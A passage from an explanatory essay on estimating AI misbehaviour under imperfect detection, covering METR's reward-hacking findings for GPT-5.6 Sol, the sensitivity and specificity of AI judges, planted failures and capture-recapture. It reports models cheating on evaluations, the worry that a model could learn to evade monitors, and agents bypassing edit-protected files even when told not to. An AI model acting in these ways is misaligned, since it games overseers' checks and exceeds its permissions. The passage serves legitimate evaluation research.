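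Detection still affects the first two estimates. Under METR's usual method, successful cheating that nobody notices counts as a success and makes the model look more capable, so the estimate would fall if METR caught more of it. Catching more wouldn't change the estimate in the last row, where successful cheating counts as a success whether or not anyone notices it.

A comparison between models can therefore go wrong if METR catches a larger share of one model's cheating. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour figure puts GPT-5.6 Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos. If METR had missed a larger share of Mythos's successful cheating than of Sol's, part of Mythos's lead would be an artefact of detection. METR does not consider any of its three figures for Sol robust. It relied instead on other test results from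 OpenAI and on the long-term trend to conclude that the model was not far ahead of its rivals.

Better detection could also have contributed to the record cheating rate. OpenAI gave METR the model's raw reasoning, whereas only 4,426 of the 10,919 transcripts in MALT include any reasoning. Access to the reasoning probably explains little of the rate, since it made little difference to METR's monitors when they looked for reward hacking. METR adds that task wording can influence how often a model cheats, which would be a real difference in behaviour rather than in detection.

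METR was somewhat reassured by how openly GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more worrying tendencies. METR said it could become more concerned about a future model that visibly misbehaved far less, since that model might have learned to avoid detection.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

If evaluators know how often a judge makes each kind of mistake, they can estimate the true rate. The recorded-risk formula from the start of this discussion gives the share of runs that a judge will flag, and rearranging it gives

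true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction for medical screening tests in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to AI judges.

Suppose a judge flags 10% of the runs from each of two models. Its specificity is 0.98 for both, but its sensitivity is 0.9 for model A and 0.6 for model B, perhaps because model B writes less about what it is doing. The true rate is 0.08 divided by 0.88, or 9.1%, for model A and 0.08 divided by 0.58, or 13.8%, for model B. Model B therefore misbehaves about 1.5 times as often as model A, even though the judge flagged them at the same rate.

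If the specificity were 0.90 instead, the corrected rate would be zero for both models, because a judge that wrongly flags 10% of harmless runs would flag 10% of all runs even if neither model misbehaved. A small error in specificity can therefore change the corrected rate a lot when misbehaviour is rare.

Low sensitivity can make the correction very large. *Catching One in Five* (2026) studied a judge of customer-service-style AI agents that handle transactions, which caught only about a fifth of the kinds of defect that people identified. With a sensitivity of about 0.2, a flagged rate of 10% could correspond to a true rate between 29% and 56%, depending on the specificity. The paper presents this range as an illustration because it measured the share of defect types caught, while the formula uses the share of individual defects caught.

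The same paper warns that a flagged rate of zero provides almost no information unless someone has measured the judge's sensitivity. A judge that never flags anything would produce a rate of zero for every model.

### Why each model needs its own error rates

A judge's accuracy needs to be measured separately for each model, even though people have to label transcripts by hand to measure it. In the example above, someone who measured sensitivity only on model A would use 0.9 for both models and conclude that both misbehave in 9.1% of runs. Pooling the two models' transcripts would not fix this, because the average sensitivity of 0.75 would give 11.0% for both.

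Lee and colleagues show that the correction still works when the labelled sample has a different mix of good and bad cases from the test, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested what happens when those rates change. Two judges marked the answers that two models, Gemma 3 and Qwen 2.5, gave to biology questions whose correct answers were known. The formula is the same, with correct answers in place of misbehaviour.

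Both judges were much better at marking Qwen's answers than Gemma's. Fiedler summarises a judge's quality as sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, so a perfect judge scores 1 and a judge that guesses scores 0. One judge, Mistral Large, scored 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma's. The table shows Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's, in percentage points, estimated with this judge.

| Method | Gemma's lead | 95% confidence interval |
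|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | |
| Judge's marks without correction | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Correction with shared error rates | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Correction with separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| Human labels for each model, refined with the judge's marks | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Gemma was slightly better, but the judge's marks put it well behind, and correcting them with shared error rates more than doubled the mistake. The correction formula divides by the judge's quality score, so a low score magnifies any error in the assumed rates. Using separate error rates removed the confident wrong answer but left an interval too wide to be useful.

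The last method, PPI++, estimates accuracy from the share of correct answers in a human-labelled sample and uses the judge only to make that estimate more precise. It correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the lead. PPI++ also did best on mathematics questions, where the two models were almost equally accurate and the judges were better. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) had already compared such methods with Rogan and Gladen's formula and, according to Fiedler, found PPI++ more precise.

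Researchers sometimes have to assume that error rates measured on one kind of case also hold for another. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a model to decide whether points made by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On a labelled sample, the model recognised 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 dissimilar ones. But the sample contained no pairs from two human reviewers, so the researchers had to assume the same accuracy for those pairs, an assumption they called plausible but untested.

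### How certain is a corrected rate?

A corrected rate has two sources of chance error, the limited number of runs and the limited number of transcripts people have labelled to measure the judge's accuracy. Lee and colleagues give a formula that combines them. Suppose evaluators test models A and B with 1,000 runs each and, for each model, have people label another 50 bad transcripts and 200 harmless ones. The 95% confidence interval is then about 6% to 12% for model A and 8% to 19% for model B. The difference between the models' rates is 4.7 percentage points, with an interval from about −1.5 to +10.9, so the evaluators could not be sure that model B is worse.

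Even with unlimited runs, the interval for the difference would still just include zero, because more runs would not improve the estimates of the judge's error rates. To narrow it further, the evaluators would need more labelled transcripts, especially bad ones from model B.

Fiedler recommends that evaluators publish the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each model, with confidence intervals, and say whether they used the same error rates for all models. If the judge performs poorly or very unevenly, he advises them to make a weaker claim instead of choosing whichever method gives the most favourable answer.

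The hardest part of measuring a judge's sensitivity is finding enough bad transcripts to label. At the 0.7% rate METR found for o3 on HCAST, people would have to read about 7,000 randomly chosen runs to collect 50. Using only cases the judge had flagged would be much quicker, but its sensitivity would look perfect because the cases it missed would be left out. Evaluators can avoid most of the reading by planting known failures among the transcripts, if these are about as hard to spot as real ones.

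## How can one test whether a feature of an AI system causes harm?

Suppose an investigator at an AI company sees more recorded harm in conversations with a chatbot function than in conversations without it. The function may cause harm, or it may only make harm easier to find. The table shows what the investigator should see in each case, and what can make each check unreliable.

| Check | If only detection differs | If the function causes harm | What can spoil the check |
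|---|---|---|---|
| Random audit | Harm is equally common in both groups | Harm is more common with the function | Too few harms in the sample |
| Severe outcomes that are hard to miss | Little or no excess | An excess, if the function causes severe harm | Too few cases, or a real harm that is rarely severe |
| Unrelated harms that come to notice the same way | An excess of these too | No excess of these | The function's users differ in other ways |
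| Timing after release | An early excess that shrinks | An excess that appears as fast as the harm develops | Some real harms are immediate, and continued searching can prolong a false excess |
| Equal search effort | The excess disappears | The excess remains | Counting harms per conversation read, when harm itself prompts the reading |
| Switching the function off | Recorded harm falls, but audited harm does not | Both fall | Other changes made at the same time |

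A feature can both cause harm and make harm easier to find. If it doubles the amount of harm and also doubles the share that reviewers find, the incident records will show four times as much harm, but a random audit will show twice as much.

The investigator can use existing records to look at severe outcomes, unrelated harms and timing, as researchers did for womb cancer and dementia. The other checks usually need new data, which public collections of incidents can't supply. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a catalogue of publicly disclosed failures by AI agents, warns that none of its counts is an estimate of how common failures are or how well a safeguard works.

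### Reading a random sample

In case B of the earlier example, where the function had no effect on harm, reviewers read every odd-looking conversation and a random 2% of the rest. They can estimate the total harm by weighting. An odd-looking harm counts once. A harm from the 2% sample counts 50 times, because reviewers read only one in 50 of the ordinary-looking conversations. The estimates are then

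with the function: 60 + (0.8 × 50) = 100

without it: 52.5 + (0.95 × 50) = 100

and the true ratio of 1 returns.

This works only on average, because the expected number of harms in the sample is 0.8 but the actual number must be whole. With the function on, there is a 45% chance that the sample contains no harms, which gives an estimate of 60. One harm gives 110 and two give 160. If reviewers find one harm in the sample with the function on and none with it off, the function appears to double harm (110 against 52.5). If they find none with it on and one with it off, it appears to prevent about 40% of harm (60 against 102.5).

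Reading more ordinary-looking conversations makes the estimate more precise. With the function on, reading a fifth of them would reduce the standard error from about 44 harms to about 13, but reviewers would have to read roughly 1,600 conversations instead of 160.

The investigator could also ignore the flags and draw a random sample from all conversations. To tell a harm rate of 1% from one of 2%, reviewers would need to read about 2,300 conversations in each group. A sample of that size gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference if it exists, and a 5% chance of reporting one if it doesn't. Telling 1% from 1.2% with the same error rates would take about 43,000 conversations per group.

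*Frontier Lag* (2026) used a random sample to estimate how many papers a literature search had missed. The search looked for papers that test large language models, and could overlook those that didn't use the expected words. The study sampled 9,815 of the 132,899 records outside the search results, and estimated that about 4,761 of the 132,899 should have been included. The search had therefore found only about 60% of the relevant papers in that field. The study used its usual automated process to decide which sampled papers qualified, so the estimate could still leave out relevant papers that the process misjudged.

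An audit can also show that a measurement isn't good enough to use. In *Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards*, Yang, Qin and colleagues (2026) examined whether AI models could reproduce published bug fixes that they might have seen in training. A program compared the models' answers with the published code. Two of the researchers then read a sample of the answers, without knowing whether each came from a well-known benchmark or a comparison set, and weighted the results to represent all the answers. They could not establish that the program caught enough of the real reproductions, so they drew no conclusion from how few it found.

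A small first audit can show where further checking would help most. In *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026), an AI model labelled LinkedIn records and people checked 350 of them. Missed cases accounted for an estimated 91% of the resulting bias, so the next round of checking needed to focus on records the model had not flagged. When the model's labels were combined with a rule about location, missed cases accounted for an estimated 51%, so both flagged and unflagged records needed more checking.

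Choosing transcripts for a reason is still useful for discovering new kinds of failure. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) suggests looking at runs with error messages, or at successes that took suspiciously few steps. Transcripts chosen this way can't show how common a failure is unless the investigator knows each transcript's chance of selection.

### Planting known failures

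When harm is rare, reviewers can read thousands of random conversations and find almost nothing. The investigator can instead plant conversations known to be harmful among the records awaiting review and see how many of them reviewers catch. This exposes no real user to them, and the investigator removes them before counting incidents. The investigator has to add them before automatic flagging, because giving them straight to reviewers would miss any failure of the flags.

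The investigator needs to measure sensitivity, the share of planted harms that reviewers catch, both with and without the function. In case A, where oddity had nothing to do with harm, reviewers would catch about 108 of 500 planted harms with the function on (21.6%) and about 35 of 500 with it off (6.9%). They had recorded 21.6 real harms with the function on and 6.9 with it off. Dividing each count by its own sensitivity gives 100 harms in each group.

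This correction assumes that planted harms are as hard to find as real ones. If they are easier to find by the same factor in both groups, the corrected counts will be too low but their ratio will still be right. The error is worse if the planted conversations are so crude that reviewers catch every one in both groups. The investigator will then wrongly conclude that detection is equal and that the function triples harm.

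Several studies suggest that planted failures are easier to detect than natural ones. *Real-Time Detection and Repair of LLM Agent Failures* (Dubey, 2026) tested monitors that raise an alarm when an AI agent's run departs from normal. The main monitor caught between 48% and 100% of injected loops, in which the agent keeps repeating itself, depending on the dataset. Among natural failures, the monitors caught only one of three fabricated results, and they ranked failed runs as no more suspicious than healthy ones. The good results on planted failures therefore did not carry over to natural ones, though there were very few natural failures and the monitors had not been recalibrated for those runs.

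A monitor may also do well only on the kinds of failure its designers had in mind. The monitor instructions in *Hacking or Just Failing?* (2026) define or illustrate score manipulation with two known tricks, and none of the instructions mention scope padding, another trick. A test that planted only the two known tricks would not show how the monitor handles an unfamiliar one.

Li, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Autoresearch*, tried to make their planted failures realistic. They took long transcripts of AI agents doing machine-learning research and had a language model insert commands that cheated on the task. The model then edited the later output to match, so that a monitor could not spot the cheating just by noticing a contradiction. The test has 128 transcripts with planted cheating and 41 with natural cheating. In a typical transcript, 0.6% of the commands were part of the cheating.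 The best monitor, Claude Opus 5, found 73% of those commands on average.

Even the natural cases may be easier to detect than average, because Li and colleagues used another AI model to search for them before people checked what it found, so the test left out any cheating that model missed. The investigator can reduce this problem by basing planted failures on harms found in a random audit, which includes harms that no flag would have picked up.

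Planted failures measure only what reviewers miss, so the investigator has to measure false alarms separately. *To Err Is Human* (2025) measured both for an AI system that looks for mistakes in published papers. The researchers measured misses by inserting 90 mistakes into 15 papers. They measured false alarms by reading all 316 potential mistakes the system had reported in a random sample of 60 papers with at least one potentially substantive mistake. An investigator who has both rates for each group can apply the correction for a judge's errors described earlier.

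### Estimating missed cases from two searches

Capture-recapture estimates how many cases two searches have both missed. Biologists developed it to count animals. They catch some, tag them and let them go, then catch a second batch. As *Inferring the size of the causal universe* (2018) explains, a second batch with few tagged animals suggests a large population. The estimate is

total = (number in first search × number in second search) / number in both.

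Suppose that with the function on, reviewers find 60 harmful conversations through the company's automatic flags and 40 through users' complaints, including 24 found both ways. The flags caught 24 of the 40 conversations found through complaints, or 60%. If they also caught 60% of all harmful conversations, the total is 60 / 0.6 = 100.

| | Function on | Function off |
|---|---|---|
| Harms found through flags | 60 | 30 |
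| Harms found through complaints | 40 | 30 |
| Harms found both ways | 24 | 9 |
| Different harms found | 76 | 51 |
| Estimated total | 100 | 100 |

The company has recorded about 1.5 times as many harms with the function on, but the estimated totals are equal. The estimate with the function off depends on an overlap of only nine cases. It would have been 150 with an overlap of six, and 75 with an overlap of 12.

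The method requires the searches to be independent. *Estimating Omissions from Searches* (2012) defines this to mean that finding an item in one search does not change its chance of being found in the other. In practice, both searches often find the same obvious cases. Suppose 50 of 100 harms are obvious and 50 are subtle, and each search finds 80% of the obvious ones and 10% of the subtle ones. Each search will find 45 harms on average, with 32.5 in common, and the estimated total will be about 62 instead of 100. But if a flag makes the company end a conversation before the user has reason to complain, the overlap will be too small and the estimate too high.

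*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) checked a similar assumption for detectors of AI-written text. The detectors tended to miss the same AI-written pages, with correlations of 0.27 and 0.18 on two test sets, which biases the estimated amount of AI text downwards. Misses were much more strongly correlated between two Pangram detectors, at 0.43 and 0.56, and the study left one of them out of its estimate. An investigator should likewise be wary of treating two judges built on similar models as separate searches. Flags and user complaints are a better pair because they rely on different evidence.

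Versions of this method exist for more than two searches. *Learning Checklists to Reduce Lottery Effects in Scientific Peer Review* (2026) used one to estimate how many problems further reviewers of a scientific paper would raise. In the average paper, the reviewers raised 27 different issues, and 81% of these were each raised by only one reviewer. When so few issues come up twice, there are probably many more to find. The study estimated that a single reviewer raises about 6% of the issues and all of a paper's reviewers together raise about 31%. The study could not count issues that no reviewer of this kind would raise, just as an investigator can't use flags and complaints to count harms that neither could reveal.

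The formula can also give a misleadingly precise answer when one search finds nothing. In *Context Engineering* (2026), one reviewer found 12 items and another found none. The basic formula would divide by zero, so the paper used a corrected version, which estimated the total at exactly 12. A reviewer who finds nothing gives almost no information about what the other one missed, so this estimate is only weak evidence that the reviewers found everything.

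### Assigning the function at random

Audits, planted failures and capture-recapture can show whether harm really is more common with the feature, but not whether the feature causes it, because people who are already in trouble may be more likely to switch the feature on. Assigning the feature at random removes this confounding.

The company should usually assign users to groups, rather than individual conversations, because one conversation can affect the next. It should then count harm per person in each group, including people who were offered the feature and never used it. A feature that led people to have twice as many conversations could double the harm to each person without changing the rate of harm per conversation.

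The voice and text trial by Fang and colleagues is a real example, but its participants knew whether they were speaking or typing, which could have influenced their questionnaire answers.

When harm has to be judged from transcripts, reviewers need to apply the same standard to conversations with the feature and conversations without it. In *One note in three* (2026), a strict AI reviewer confirmed 9.3% of 1,295 possible errors in notes written by AI systems that listen to medical consultations, while a more lenient one confirmed 17.8%. If a company used the strict reviewer for one group of conversations and the lenient one for the other, the harm rate could appear 1.9 times as high in the second group even if there were no real difference.

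Reviewers also should not know which group a transcript came from. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI agents with different assigned personas analysed the same data. People with doctoral-level training in statistics looked for serious errors in 40 randomly selected analyses. They did not know which persona had produced each analysis, or that an AI agent had done the work.

Developers can sometimes test a feature without involving users by running the same tasks with and without it. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut off 100 real coding sessions partway through. An AI model then played the user while the model under test continued the work. In one scenario, the model had to change an edit-protected file, and all three models tested sometimes bypassed the protection. When Lim and Neo added an explicit instruction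 not to bypass it, GPT-5.6 Terra and DeepSeek V4 Pro stopped doing so entirely, but Kimi K3 still sometimes did.

Because Lim and Neo reused the same sessions, differences between real users or their projects can't easily explain the result. The method works only if the models behave as they would in ordinary use. An AI judge could hardly tell the continued sessions from real ones, and models said something to suggest they might be in a test in only five of 900. But the study measured what models did in simulated sessions, so it could not show how often the same behaviour harms real people.

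Random assignment and blind review don't guarantee equal detection, as the finasteride trial showed. Suppose the feature being tested gives a chatbot memory of earlier conversations. The chatbot has encouraged a user's delusion for weeks, but a reviewer sees only the latest conversation. With memory on, the chatbot may mention what they discussed before, and the reviewer will recognise the problem. With memory off, the same conversation may look like a single strange question. References to earlier conversations can also reveal which group the user is in, even if the company has removed every label.

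The company could avoid much of the detection bias by having reviewers read several weeks of conversations from each selected user. It could also plant the same harmful histories in both groups to check that reviewers find them equally often. In addition, it could ask all users about their health at fixed times. People in one group may be less likely to answer, so the company would need to follow up with those who don't reply.

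### Deciding before the results are in

These tests take time, and if the feature is dangerous, people will suffer harm while the company waits for the results. But switching off a harmless feature deprives people of something useful, and perhaps of something that protects them.

Whether to switch the function off depends on how likely it is to cause harm and how bad each mistake would be. Suppose the company considers leaving a harmful function on for a week four times as bad as leaving a harmless one off for a week. It should then switch the function off if the probability of harm is above 20%, because at 20% the two choices are equally bad on average (4 × 20% = 1 × 80%).

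If the investigator thinks there is a 30% chance that the function doubles the rate of harm from 1% to 2%, and a 70% chance that it has no effect, the company should switch the function off for now and audit 2,300 stored conversations from each group. If the audit finds significantly more harm with the function, the probability that it causes harm rises to about 93% and it should stay off. If not, the probability falls to about 8% and the company can switch it back on. The 30% and the weight of four are both judgements, but writing them down before the audit makes it harder to adjust them to suit the result.

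Like the voice and text trial, an audit can easily miss a rare, severe harm. If one conversation in 10,000 leads to a suicide attempt, a random sample of 2,300 has a 79% chance of containing no such case. A company worried about this kind of harm needs to investigate individual cases closely and may have to restrict a function on weaker evidence. It could start with the people most at risk, for example by turning off a companion mode for teenagers.

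Governments face the same choice with less information. Abraham and colleagues propose that experts classify each type of AI incident by phase, as health agencies did during the covid-19 pandemic when case counts were incomplete. A rare harm might call only for monitoring, while one growing faster than the use of the technology might justify compulsory reporting and audits. In the first phase, nobody has yet recorded an incident, but they note that harm may still have occurred.

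Mengesha and colleagues show why a falling rate of harm may not be reassuring on its own. They estimate that American users had about 4 million conversations in 2024 in which they sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and 12 million in 2025. Chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it in roughly 2.4 million and 4 million of these. The rate therefore fell from about 60% to 33%, while the number of bad responses rose by two thirds. The absolute figures are probably too high, because the researchers apply OpenAI's results on especially challenging conversations to all conversations of this kind. They classify the trend as "mitigating", which in their scheme calls for continued monitoring in case the safeguards fail, but give this classification a probability of only 59%.

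A company can often reduce the risk while testing for harm by switching the feature off for a randomly chosen half of its users. This halves the number of people exposed and creates a comparison group. It is hard to defend if the suspected harm is severe and the evidence is already strong, because the other half remain exposed. In that case, the company can switch the feature off for everyone. If later evidence is reassuring, it can restore the feature for a random group first and apply the same blind review to users with and without it.
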